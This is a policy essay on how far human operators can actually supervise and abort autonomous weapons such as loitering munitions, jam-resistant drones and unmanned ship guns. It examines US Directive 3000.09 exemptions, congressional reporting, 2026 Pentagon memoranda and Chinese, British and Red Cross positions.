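| Who picks the target | The program, after launch | The operator, while the drone circles |
| Stopping it after launch | No human role | The operator can call off the attack |
| Effect of jamming the link | None, since it needs no link | The operator may lose both the view and the abort |

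FlightGlobal reports that the operator of Harop, a drone with a 23-kilogram warhead, can select targets over a satellite link throughout its six-hour flight. An IAI source told Vayu Aerospace that the operator decides when to attack and when to abort, and that the company added a person to greatly reduce collateral damage. This claim comes from the manufacturer, but the reasoning is sound. A radar signal can reveal the type of radar, but not whether civilians are beside it or friendly troops have just captured it. A camera might show the civilians, but probably not that the radar had been captured.

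IAI does not appear to have published how late a Harop attack can be aborted, in either seconds or metres. The closest statement concerns the Mini Harpy, a smaller munition that combines features of the Harpy and Harop. Janes quotes the company as promising "control up to the last moment, including cessation of attack at any stage". This can't be literally true, because the order takes time to arrive and the aircraft takes time to turn. It is also unclear what Harop does if the link fails during its dive. If it continues the attack, the ability to abort late is much less useful.

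Harpy's program has a narrower and easier task than one that has to tell an army truck from an ambulance, because few civilian objects transmit like an air defence radar. But the person who launches Harpy has to rule out mistakes hours before it strikes.

Under the 2023 US Directive, a weapon like Harpy would need senior review because its program picks the target and nobody can intervene. A weapon like Harop would be exempt as semi-autonomous if it had no autonomous mode, whether or not an operator could abort its attack.

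### Drones that finish the attack alone

In Ukraine, a pilot flying a small attack drone by video often loses the picture in the last stretch of the flight, because jammers protect the target or the drone drops behind a hill. The drone then falls or drifts off course unless it has onboard guidance, which is meant to cover this stretch. The pilot marks a target on the screen, and the software follows it from frame to frame and keeps steering the drone towards it after the signal disappears.

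Such guidance is well documented. CSIS describes automatic target recognition and navigation assistance as already routine in Ukraine. According to Just Security, the drones Ukraine sent against Russian airfields in Operation Spiderweb in June 2025 could adjust their flight path after losing the pilot's signal and detonate on impact. Operators had still picked the final targets by hand. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, could also pursue a selected target after losing the connection. The number of attacks that end without a link is not public.

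Claims that drones choose their own targets in combat are much less certain. Russia deployed the V2U in February 2025. Ukrainian intelligence called it an autonomous munition, and it can reportedly find, select and attack a target with no operator. CSIS analysts write that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy and that Russia has come closest with the V2U, but later in the same analysis they write that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. A 2021 United Nations report described the use of the Turkish Kargu-2 in Libya without a data connection to an operator. Some analysts took this to mean full autonomy, but the drone's maker disputes that.

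Once jamming has cut the link, the pilot can no longer stop the attack. If a bus passes in front of the armoured vehicle and the software starts following the bus, the pilot cannot see this, and pressing abort has no effect. The same is true if the soldiers in the vehicle come out with their hands up.

Under the Directive, a drone that finishes an attack on the target its pilot chose is still semi-autonomous, like a fire-and-forget missile. It counts as autonomous if it is designed to pick another target after losing the signal.

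Onboard guidance can also make an attack safer. If a drone with a live warhead is jammed, hitting the vehicle its pilot has just identified may be better than coming down wherever it drifts. The pilot has also deliberately chosen that target, usually only seconds earlier.

A designer can have a remotely piloted machine respond to a jammed link by going home, circling until the link returns or finishing only the attack that somebody has approved. Each option gives up some of what the commander sent the machine to do. In CSIS's *The State of DOD AI and Autonomy Policy* (2024), a published conversation with Michael Horowitz, Gregory Allen put the choice more starkly, saying that a remotely piloted machine with a jammed link is "either... useless or it's autonomous". Horowitz agreed.

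Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, has since argued that people put too much weight on the veto. He gives the example of a pilot who fires a missile that uses computer vision to search for a target where no signal can reach the missile. Nobody can overrule it after launch, but Horowitz thinks there is enough human judgment because a commander has authorised the use of force and a pilot has launched the weapon. He may well be right, but such a missile is not operator-supervised, so if its program picks the target, it would have to pass the senior review. His argument supports fielding some weapons that nobody can stop, after a careful look at them, but not treating a weapon as supervised when its supervisor is likely to lose contact with it.

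### Limits that work without a person

Designers can limit in advance what a weapon can do, so that an error stays small even if nobody intervenes. The 2023 Directive's rule about the intended time and area works this way. A weapon that has lost its link can't ask an operator for input, so under this rule it can only end the engagement. Scharre reads the rule as a ban on fielding autonomous weapons without bounds in time and geography. But the Pentagon sets no maximum for either, so a commander could intend a very large area and a very long search.

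| Limit | What it prevents | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | A search that goes on after conditions on the ground have changed | A wrong target attacked within the time allowed |
| Geographic limit | Attacks outside a chosen area | A wrong target inside the area, or a boundary in the wrong place because of a navigation error |
| Self-destruction | A lost munition that keeps hunting or lands unexploded | A wrong target that the program treats as correct, and harm from falling debris |
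| Holding fire when the link fails | New attacks that nobody can stop | Errors that the operator doesn't notice while the link works |

Limiting both the duration and the area of a search can greatly reduce the expected number of mistakes, even without a supervisor. Suppose a drone searches a square with 2-kilometre sides for an hour. Four civilian vehicles are in the square at the start and six more enter during the hour, so the drone could encounter ten. If its program misclassifies 2% of them as military, the expected number of mistakes is 0.2 per mission, or one in every five missions. Now suppose the search lasts ten minutes and the square has 1-kilometre sides. If the vehicles are evenly spread and the number entering falls with the length of the boundary, the drone could encounter about 1.5 of them, and the expected number of mistakes falls by 85%, to 0.03.

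The limits can't prevent the remaining errors. The program can still mistake an ambulance in the permitted square during the permitted ten minutes for a proper target, just as the Patriot computer mistook the Tornado for a missile. Tighter limits also have a military disadvantage, because the drone will miss enemy vehicles that have left the square.

Geographic limits can also fail because they depend on the weapon working out its own position. If an enemy feeds a drone false satellite signals, its program may treat a village outside the permitted area as inside it. Jamming that cuts the radio link often disrupts satellite navigation too, so the operator's veto and the geographic limit can fail at the same time.

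An operator can order a drone to destroy itself only while the radio link works. Self-destruction triggered by a timer or the edge of an area misses the same problems that time and area limits miss. A designer could make the drone destroy itself whenever the link drops, but an enemy with a cheap jammer could then destroy every drone in range, and the pieces might land on people. That is one reason armed forces facing heavy jamming have chosen onboard guidance instead.

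### One person, many weapons

Remote weapons are attractive partly because one person might run several. Engineers estimate how many with a measure called *fan-out*, which Olsen and Goodrich proposed in 2003:

*fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1*

Neglect time is how long the operator can leave a vehicle alone before its performance becomes unacceptable, and interaction time is how long each intervention takes. If a drone can be left alone for 180 seconds and each intervention takes 30, the operator can attend to six others before the first needs help again, for a total of seven drones.

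Measured times give a similar answer. In preliminary trials for *FleetScape* (2026), a study of pilots supervising inspection drones, each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds, and taking manual control took about 38 seconds, including 5 to understand the situation. The 263 seconds already include the time spent intervening, so the estimate is 263 ÷ 38, or about 6.9 drones per pilot, without adding one. Other kinds of intervention took different amounts of time, so seven drones is only a rough estimate. The researchers then tested fleets of 5, 10 and 15.

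Other studies mostly report similar numbers. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) summarises user tests by Olsen and Wood in which the benefit of adding simulated search robots levelled off at about eight, though the researchers thought this depended heavily on the task. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) cites earlier work in which one operator could command eight to twelve robots. In the field trials for *Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions* (2022), a team exploring large sites settled on six robots. Its interface could have handled more, but extra robots would have strained the radio links and added to the supervisor's workload.

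According to *GURU* (2026), field studies for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, showed that one person could supervise 100 robots of different kinds, far more than the numbers above. However, the measured workload repeatedly crossed the threshold for overload. The result is consistent with the formula, because an operator who sends one command to twenty robots spends a twentieth of the interaction time on each, which raises the fan-out.

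One order can stop a hundred drones at once, but to veto only a bad attack, the supervisor has to check each target separately to find the drone that has picked the wrong one. Stopping all hundred to save one bus also ends ninety-nine attacks that may have been correct, much as switching off a ship's gun leaves the ship exposed.

Fan-out also overstates how many weapons one person can supervise, because it measures how many vehicles a person can keep working acceptably. A search robot that waits half a minute for help loses only that time, but the diving drone in the earlier example left its operator one second to spare. With the *FleetScape* times and only three drones, if requests for help came at random, there would be a roughly 29% chance that the operator was busy with one of the others when a drone needed attention (2 × 38 ÷ 263). With seven drones, the operator would be busy nearly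 all the time. In a saturation attack the requests arrive together, which makes a delay more likely.

Actual practice is more cautious than any of this. CSIS reports that a typical drone strike by either side in Ukraine takes three to six people for a single drone. But in 2024 Horowitz described a Pentagon plan to field several thousand autonomous systems, cheap enough to lose, within two years. At seven vehicles per supervisor, 3,000 vehicles in use at once would need about 430 supervisors on duty, plus others to relieve them. DARPA has also tested having one commander supervise several cooperating aircraft, and it ran some of the trials with communications offline. During those periods, the commander could not have stopped any of the aircraft by radio.

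### A gun on a boat with nobody aboard

Weapons covered by the 2023 exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels can combine the delays of a remote link with the speed of a close-in gun. For example, a gun on an uncrewed boat might shoot down attack drones by itself while an operator watches from a ship 40 kilometres away. If the link adds one second in total, a gun with the Phalanx's rate of fire shoots another 75 rounds before it stops. If jamming cuts the link, the operator can't stop the gun.

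The boat has no sailors to protect. It can still be worth defending, because it may carry missiles or sensors that nearby crewed ships depend on, and an enemy that can sink such boats cheaply will do so. That is a reason to arm the boat, but not obviously a reason to exempt its gun from senior review.

The Pentagon does not appear to have published a reason for the exemption that is specific to uncrewed vehicles. The closest is Horowitz's explanation that defences for bases and ships are exempt because such weapons have existed for decades and the ordinary reviews are enough to make them safe. But those decades of experience come from guns with a crew close by. He also argues that autonomy is more valuable because American forces may have to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. Unreliable communications also make supervision less dependable, and this exemption covers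 only supervised weapons.

A more practical reason is to avoid delay and paperwork. Horowitz called getting several of the department's most senior officials to approve a weapon twice "a huge bureaucratic lift". That burden matters to a navy that wants many uncrewed boats soon, but less than it seems, because the officials approve a design rather than each gun, so one pair of approvals could cover a thousand identical boats.

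When the Pentagon published the revision, Horowitz called the changes relatively minor. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, noted that the military could now put a supervised weapon as powerful as Aegis on an uncrewed vessel without special approval.

Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that in enemy territory almost any weapon could count as defending the drone that carries it. His example was a robot dog that carries supplies and has an automatic cannon to protect itself. If it wandered near enemy tanks, it could fight them without the weapon having had a senior review, as long as it didn't target people, though tanks usually have crews. A Pentagon lawyer could answer that a robot sent to seek combat isn't defending itself. But the Directive doesn't define "defending", and the service that wants the weapon is the first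 to judge what counts.

Human Rights Watch objected that the Pentagon had loosened the rules for weapons that attack equipment, but accepted that an exception for local defence against time-critical or saturation attacks "may be legitimate". The exemption for uncrewed vehicles doesn't include those conditions, so the concession doesn't cover the boat.

There is also a dispute over whether the gun may fire when the link fails. Breaking Defense, discussing the similar change for networked defence of bases and ships, concluded that a weapon may still fire when its remote operator can neither see nor give orders. That could save lives if an enemy jams the network before a missile attack, but it could also kill people if the system fires by mistake. The definition of a supervised weapon, read strictly, would require the gun to hold fire.

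That strict reading could be deadly for a crewed ship, since an enemy could silence the gun with a jammer and then attack the crew. It is acceptable for the uncrewed boat, because holding fire whenever the gun loses contact with its operator risks only the boat, and continuing to fire could kill a friendly helicopter crew. The boat therefore has the weakest claim to a lighter review, since waiting for a person does the least harm there and a veto is least reliable.

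The question is becoming more pressing. Just Security mentions Project Whiplash, a reported effort to build autonomous armed jet skis. Vincent reports that the September memorandum on counter-drone weapons is meant to shorten a historically slow approval process. According to NDTV, the Pentagon warns in its unpublished targeting doctrine of April 2026 that the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". If the Pentagon keeps the exemption in the rewritten Directive, it could limit the exemption to guns that hold fire when the link drops and that attack only uncrewed targets. Some boats would be lost under those limits, and a gun that needed to do more could still go through senior review.

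## How the review has been used since 2012

Sending the uncrewed boat's gun to senior review would help only if the review catches bad weapons. Outsiders can't judge whether it does, because the Pentagon doesn't appear to have named any weapon that went through it.

### What the Pentagon has disclosed

In March 2019, more than six years after the first version of the Directive, a Pentagon spokesperson said "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". Officials became less open after the 2023 revision, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*. That summer Horowitz said officials were always discussing different systems, but he couldn't comment on any of them. In September a spokesperson declined to discuss particular weapons, and had nothing to add when the reporter asked whether the Pentagon had assessed any autonomous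 weapon at all.

At a conference in August 2023, a senior Pentagon expert on autonomy told DefenseScoop, "We have started that process", but wouldn't give details because the matter was "not unclassified". This is the best public evidence that anyone has used the review, but it is weak, because the expert may have meant either a full review of a weapon or only early talks in the new working group about whether some weapon needed one.

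Little has become public since. The Congressional Research Service noted in March 2026 that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing lethal autonomous weapons. In June the Pentagon was still "largely unforthcoming" about how it applied the policy, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*.

Some of this secrecy is reasonable. An enemy could use a list of reviewed weapons to learn which American weapons can pick targets alone, and so which ones are worth trying to fool. But the number of reviewed weapons alone would reveal very little, and the Pentagon published that number, then zero, in 2019.

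### Why no weapon had needed review by 2019

The review may have deterred programme managers, who might choose a different design or never propose a weapon if three senior officials had to approve it twice. Horowitz pointed out to Breaking Defense that the Directive doesn't prohibit any particular weapon, so the deterrent would have been the time, the paperwork and the risk of a refusal. If this explanation is right, the review kept some risky weapons out of service without officials meeting to discuss one, and it may have kept out some good ones too.

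Alternatively, the exemptions may have covered every weapon the services wanted. Missiles and drones whose operators pick the target need no review, and new defensive weapons similar to Phalanx and Aegis could qualify for the exemption for crewed ships and bases. Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary who signed the 2023 version, said the military had been working with autonomous weapons "for decades" and gave Phalanx and Aegis as examples. The Pentagon could have that experience without having reviewed any autonomous weapons.

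The 2019 statement fits both explanations. It also fits a third, that few new autonomous weapons had reached formal development, the stage at which the first approval is required.

Deterrence and exemption can also affect the same weapon. Suppose a company designs a drone that finds and attacks vehicles by itself, and the service that wants it would like to avoid senior review. The engineers could remove the autonomous mode and have an operator choose every target. The review would then have changed the weapon, arguably for the better, without any senior official looking at it. Alternatively, the service could keep the autonomous mode, describe the drone as a defence for an uncrewed boat and add an override that nobody could use in time, in which case the review would have changed only the paperwork.

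The Pentagon's files could help to tell these cases apart. If they contain many exempt weapons with weak accounts of how the operator would step in, that would suggest that risky projects had skipped review through the exemptions. If they contain many abandoned or redesigned proposals, that would suggest that the review had deterred risky projects. Without those files, the zero is poor evidence either way about whether the review works.

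The number is also old and describes the 2012 version. Since 2023 the exemptions have covered more weapons, including guns on uncrewed boats. The Pentagon has also wanted many more drones. Under its Replicator programme, it planned to field thousands within two years, though Hicks said that these systems were "not synonymous" with autonomous weapons.

### What Congress must be told

Congress has added three reporting duties to its annual defence authorisation acts, which set policy for the armed forces. The Congressional Research Service summarises them:

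| Act | What the Pentagon must report | When |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024, section 251 | Any change to the Directive, with a description and the reasons | Within 30 days of the change |
| Fiscal 2025, section 1066 | The approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons | Every year until the end of 2029 |
| Fiscal 2026, section 1061 | Any waiver issued under the Directive | Whenever the Pentagon issues one |

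The duty to report waivers matters because the 2023 Directive lets the deputy secretary waive senior review without announcing it. Because the Pentagon must also report changes, it can't lawfully keep a rewritten Directive from the defence committees for more than a month, even if it never publishes the text.

The reporting requirements are weakest on exemptions. None of the three acts, as the Congressional Research Service (CRS) describes them, specifically requires a notice when a military service decides that its new gun is exempt. The yearly report might include such a gun, depending on what the Pentagon counts as a lethal autonomous weapon. CRS uses the term for weapons with a human "out of the loop" and contrasts them with supervised ones. If the Pentagon does the same, a supervised gun could enter use without appearing in any of these reports.

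That leaves Congress best informed about waivers and worst informed about exemptions, which a service can use by itself.

### The order to rewrite the Directive

On 5 June 2026, the president ordered that the Directive be updated by 3 September and reviewed yearly. The order is one sentence in a long document, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). CSIS notes that the Directive never had a fixed revision cycle before.

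The update has to follow the memorandum's general policy, which requires agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but also to make sure that AI is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The president didn't specify whether senior review is an unnecessary barrier or a way to meet the second requirement, so officials could use the memorandum to justify either cutting the review or keeping it.

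The memorandum's definition of "controllability" could matter a great deal for supervised weapons. It means being able to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". This is similar to the 2023 Directive's definition of a supervised weapon, but it doesn't require the person to act before damage becomes unacceptable. A crew that switched off its gun only after the gun had destroyed a friendly helicopter would meet the memorandum's definition. If the drafters replaced the Directive's test with the memorandum's, they would remove the time limit on which the exemption depends, and many readers might not notice.

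CSIS instead argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should include the software that commands drones and missiles, as well as the drones and missiles themselves, since the software may be what selects the target. This would bring more systems under the Directive, but it wouldn't necessarily send more of them to senior review. A program that assigns interceptors to incoming drones around a base could still qualify as supervised, networked defence.

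In early December 2026, three months after the deadline, the latest public text still appeared to be the Department of Defense version that took effect on 25 January 2023.

Senator Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former marine, sent Hegseth six questions a week after the order and requested answers by 26 June. He asked about friendly fire, and also how the Pentagon would protect civilians in countries that host American forces and whether it had told those countries about autonomous weapons on their territory.

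One of his questions was about accidents that an enemy causes on purpose. If an enemy tricks an American weapon into killing local civilians, the host government might close a base or its airspace to American forces. A supervisor is weaker protection against this than against an ordinary malfunction, because an enemy who can fool the program will probably also try to falsify what the supervisor sees on screen.

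The senator told NOTUS the following week that he had not heard back, though his deadline was still days away (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published an answer since.

Horowitz told NOTUS that he wasn't very worried about the rewrite, because he trusts the military to want weapons that work reliably. His reasoning has some merit, since no commander wants a gun that shoots at friendly helicopters. But the Army wanted Patriot to be reliable too, and it still accepted a weak identification system that had repeatedly failed in exercises.

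### The House and Senate bills

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill for fiscal 2027 that would write the 2023 review process into law (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). If the bill became law, the Pentagon would need Congress to change that process, which it can now change by rewriting its own directive.

The bill also has requirements that bear directly on supervision. Weapons would have to:

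- let human operators supervise them, with some method of intervening or ending an attack;
- have fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control;
- give the people controlling them adequate monitoring data;
- keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target.

A strict reading of the bill's requirement for a way to intervene might rule out weapons that the 2023 Directive allows after senior review, such as Harpy-like weapons that nobody can call back. The senators probably didn't intend a ban, because they also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. Liang mentions no standard for how quickly an operator must be able to stop a weapon, so a slow override might still satisfy the bill.

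The committee's planned incident repository may be more useful than any of these requirements. It would hold data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The public record of close-in guns lacks near misses. With a few years of honest reports, the services could start to compare the bad engagements that people stopped with those they didn't. But crews would have to report mistakes that hurt nobody, which they may be reluctant to do.

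The bill would also make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for checking that these weapons work under realistic conditions. The Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

The House committee's version is shorter. It requires the Pentagon to update the Directive and consider many of the same issues, but lets the Pentagon decide most of them.

Neither bill was law in mid-November, according to *Defense Readout* (2026), a defence industry briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The House passed its version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. On 14 July, the Senate had voted 50 to 46 on whether to take up its own bill, short of the 60 votes needed, and it hadn't returned to it by November. Committee staff were negotiating a compromise.

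If Congress doesn't finish by 3 January 2027, both bills expire. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Jack Reed is in line to chair the committee that would write the next version. Reed introduced much of the Senate language with Chris Coons, so the supervision rules could return in a later bill, but any delay gives the Pentagon more time to rewrite the Directive without those rules.

### The April 2026 targeting doctrine

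In April, before the president's order, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine, which describes how American forces decide what to fire at. The doctrine doesn't govern which weapons the services may buy or field, so it exempts nothing from senior review. But it does show that planners expect commanders who use such weapons to more often let AI start an action while a person monitors it and can veto it, instead of requiring approval first.

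According to Bloomberg's report, which NDTV carried, the planners also warned against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and wrote in an appendix that "automation is not a replacement for human thinking". They said relying exclusively on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, which the doctrine does not supply. A Joint Staff spokesperson said the revision had taken several years and drew on exercises and wargames. The newest public edition dates from 2018.

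The Pentagon told Bloomberg that its AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". This may be accurate and still leave out most supervised weapons. A Phalanx in automatic mode, for example, selects targets with ordinary software, which the Pentagon may not count as AI. The passage that worried people was also about the future, which the reply did not address.

Another official told NOTUS that under the Directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". In the usual sense of "in the loop", this contradicts the Directive's definition of an autonomous weapon and repeats the confusion that Allen complained about in 2022. The statement is defensible if the phrase means only that somebody is responsible for the weapon.

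### The counter-drone memorandum

Hegseth's memorandum of 28 September 2026 has changed the approval of weapons more directly than anything else the Pentagon has published this year. It is meant to get counter-drone equipment to bases and other sites in the United States faster, and it gives a coordinating role to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, a Pentagon-led group that Hegseth set up in 2025. The Pentagon's press release, reprinted as The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, lists four approvals that the memorandum is supposed to speed up:

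| Approval | Its purpose | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to operate | Clears a system to run on military networks | A single process, taking days or weeks instead of months for tested systems |
| Radio spectrum | Clears the frequencies a system uses | Officials review the process and recommend ways to speed it up |
| Weapons safety review | Looks for hazards and ways to reduce them | No repeat for the same system, configuration and use, unless a material change creates a new risk |
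| Legal review | Checks the weapon against the law | Generally finished within ten days of receiving the necessary information |

This list does not include senior review, and neither the press release nor ExecutiveGov's longer summary mentions the Directive. The release states that the rules for operational use of counter-drone systems stay the same. So the memorandum most likely does not change senior review.

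It could still put pressure on the senior officials. Every "approval barrier" needs an owner, a timetable and a route for complaints, and if an approval authority hasn't acted within 30 days, whoever made the request must tell Hegseth's office. Three officials considering a counter-drone gun that isn't exempt look very much like an approval authority, so the 30-day rule would cover them if read broadly. The question won't arise for the many counter-drone guns that are exempt from senior review, which get only the ordinary checks.

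Of those checks, the safety review is the most relevant to the human veto, because engineers should use it to ask whether a crew has time to catch a mistake. Repeating it for the same gun in the same job is usually a waste, but officials have to decide what counts as the same use. A gun at a remote desert base and a gun at a base beside a civilian airport both defend a base against drones, but many more innocent aircraft fly past the second gun. If officials count both as one use, they could move the gun from the desert to the airport without asking how often its operators would now have to intervene. They could instead treat the busier sky as a material change, which seems the better reading.

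The memorandum's main idea is that delay is itself a risk. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, quotes the task force's spokesman as saying that it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat". This is a fair point, and some invented numbers show when it should win. Suppose an undefended base has a 1% chance each month of a deadly drone strike, and a new gun would stop every one. Holding the gun back for a three-month safety review then costs 0.03 expected strikes. Suppose there is also a one-in-five chance that the review would find a fault which, left alone for five years, would give the gun a 0.5% chance each month of hitting a friendly aircraft. The review then prevents 0.06 expected accidents:

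*0.2 × 0.005 × 60 = 0.06*

Waiting is worthwhile here because the fault lasts for years, far longer than the three-month delay. If strikes were three times as likely, the loss from the delay would be 0.09, and the base should get the gun first.

Interim approval can be better than either. If the base gets the gun at once and engineers finish the review while it is in use, the fault lasts only three months, and the expected number of accidents is 0.003. But this works only if the engineers finish and somebody withdraws or changes the approval when they find a fault, even though a commander who has relied on the gun for three months will not want to give it up.

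The paperwork also encourages officials to approve requests. Anyone who rejects a request has to sign an explanation and send it to the task force. The published summaries describe no similar requirement for officials who approve a gun too early. An official with a real but modest doubt about a gun's software may decide that rejecting the request isn't worth the trouble.

Vincent reports that most of the changes in the corrected copy, dated 5 November, concern lawyers. The September text had assigned a particular deputy general counsel to support these programmes, and the corrected copy drops that assignment. The services now send finished legal reviews to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's own legal adviser. The correction also deletes a line about who would help coordinate a "fielding review". This was probably the legal check before a weapon enters service, since the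 line was about the same deputy general counsel. Its deletion doesn't appear to affect senior review. Officials must still record delays and refusals as a "risk of inaction".

The ten-day limit may be harmless for a familiar gun, because lawyers can reuse earlier work, but it is more worrying for a new program that picks its own targets. The lawyers may need to know how the program behaves when a light aircraft flies slowly towards a base, and testing this may take more than ten days. The ten days start only when the lawyers have the necessary information, so a careful lawyer could say that the file is incomplete, but would then have to explain the delay.

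### What the auditors found

Faster approvals require enough people to check the weapons. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the audit of 14 October 2026 whose survey results KJZZ reported, mostly examines the Pentagon's capacity to oversee AI. It doesn't audit senior review, but the subjects overlap because the chief digital and AI officer, whose office oversees responsible AI, also has a representative in the working group that advises on autonomous weapons.

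In February, the Pentagon counted 378 uses of AI across the department, and its division that promotes responsible AI had three people. The services run their own projects, so the division doesn't have to inspect each use, but three people can't give much help to all of them. By April, the Pentagon had not completed 29 of the 64 efforts in its responsible-AI plan, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

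The council where the services discuss these problems stopped meeting in late 2024 and did not meet again until August 2025. Officials told the auditors that the division had been busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI. Four parts of the department said that during the gap they had difficulties that more collaboration might have eased. When meetings resumed, the council still had no charter defining who does what or how often it meets.

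The auditors surveyed ten parts of the department about one project each, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. Most had taken at least first steps towards following the Pentagon's principles. Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the project in operations, KJZZ reports. That may reflect careful checking, since a thorough review of a targeting system would probably find some risks. It is more troubling that four officials' requirements didn't match the principles and that three officials didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system once it was in use. Monitoring a supervised weapon is how a service would find out that its operators keep missing the same error.

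Ten projects out of 378 are too few for a precise estimate. Even if the auditors had picked them at random, a result of four out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 12% to 74%. The survey is better evidence that these problems exist than of how common they are.

The principles also have limited force. Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, told KJZZ that the six principles come from a memo, not a formal instruction. In a speech in January, Hegseth said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

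The auditors recommended that the Pentagon write a charter for the council and act on staffing. The Pentagon agreed to both but had done neither by 22 October. Officials had already told the auditors they were unlikely to fill the empty posts while the office was being reorganised under the under secretary for research and engineering. That under secretary is one of the officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development.

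## The power to terminate in other states' rules and in treaty talks

Under the US Directive, an operator's power to stop a defensive gun affects who has to approve it, but the Pentagon may still field a gun that nobody can stop if senior officials approve it. China has proposed using the same power to separate acceptable weapons from unacceptable ones. Britain and the UN text treat it as one form of human control among several.

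### China's five marks

In 2018 China gave the UN talks on autonomous weapons a position paper with five marks of the systems it thought states should be discussing:

- The weapon carries enough force to kill.
- No human intervenes in or controls any part of its task.
- "Once started there is no way to terminate the device".
- It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios or targets.
- It learns by itself and may develop beyond what people expect.

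In a second paper in 2022, China used these characteristics to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. It said "acceptable" ones may be highly autonomous but stay under human control, comply with the law of war and can be suspended by a person at any time.

The natural reading is that an unacceptable weapon must have all five marks, and hardly any real weapon does. The Chinese navy's Type 1130, an eleven-barrelled gun that does much the same job as the Phalanx, would be acceptable as long as a sailor can switch it off. The paper sets no time limit for switching a weapon off, so a gun that a sailor could stop only after it had hit a friendly helicopter would also be acceptable.

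The Israeli Harpy falls between China's "acceptable" and "unacceptable" categories. It isn't acceptable because nobody can call it back, and people must be able to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time. But it attacks only radars that match its library and doesn't learn, so it isn't unacceptable either. China's papers don't settle what should happen to weapons in this gap, where some of the most worrying ones are likely to be.

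China may have wanted a category so extreme that every state could agree to ban it. In 2018 it also said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. A narrow ban is easier to negotiate than a broad one, but a designer could easily avoid this one by adding an off switch.

### Britain and the Political Declaration

The policy that Britain's Ministry of Defence set out in 2022 requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets. The ministry explained that this could mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting its limits beforehand. The policy therefore doesn't require that a person be able to stop the weapon. A commander who confines a drone to a small area for ten minutes might comply even if nobody can reach the drone by radio.

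This flexibility has some merit, because a policy that required a veto could encourage designers to add one that doesn't work. But outsiders can't tell from the term "context-appropriate" whether a particular weapon has too little human involvement. The ministry could decide case by case, and the public might never learn how it decided.

The approval duties are in JSP 936, the ministry's 2024 rules on dependable AI. Each defence organisation must appoint a senior officer responsible for AI, and projects with greater ethical risks need approval from more senior people. A reliable override could lower a project's reported risk, but the rules don't appear to give supervised weapons a separate exemption. The rules apply only to AI, so a gun that picks targets with ordinary software may fall outside them. The American Directive covers such guns as well as those that use AI.

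At the UN talks in September 2026, Britain welcomed the expert group's report and asked for a new mandate that could "command broad support", according to *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a UN transcript of a preparatory meeting. Britain didn't call for a binding treaty or announce any change to its own policy.

The United States wrote a softer form of the duty to stop a weapon into the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which it launched in 2023. The February text called on states to design military AI so that people could disengage or deactivate it. The November text is less firm. It says endorsing states should have safeguards against failures, including the ability to respond, and gives "disengaging or deactivating deployed systems, when such systems demonstrate unintended behavior" as an example.

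The declaration isn't legally binding. It doesn't bar states from fielding weapons that can't be deactivated, or require anyone to deactivate a weapon before it does harm. A state could endorse it and still buy a munition that nobody can recall, provided it had other safeguards.

Fifty-eight states had endorsed the declaration by 27 November 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service. Its March 2026 briefing repeats that count and mentions no withdrawals, which is weak evidence that all 58 still support the declaration. The count also predates the current American administration. For American weapons that use AI, the Pentagon's AI principles matter more than the declaration because the 2023 Directive makes them compulsory.

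### The Red Cross: limits as well as a veto

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps develop the law of armed conflict, has proposed stricter rules since 2021. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people can't predict well enough, and those that target people. For all the others, it proposes a combination of limits:

- **Targets:** for example, only objects that are military by nature.
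- **Duration, area and scale:** small enough for a person to judge a specific attack.
- **Situations:** for example, only places where there are no civilians.
- **Supervision:** a person can intervene and deactivate the weapon in time.

Under this scheme, a weapon that fails another test is banned even if its operator can veto its attacks. A base-defense gun that selects people as targets would be banned however quickly its operator could stop it, while the United States would send the same gun to senior review. The scheme also requires supervision even when a weapon operates under tight limits on time and area.

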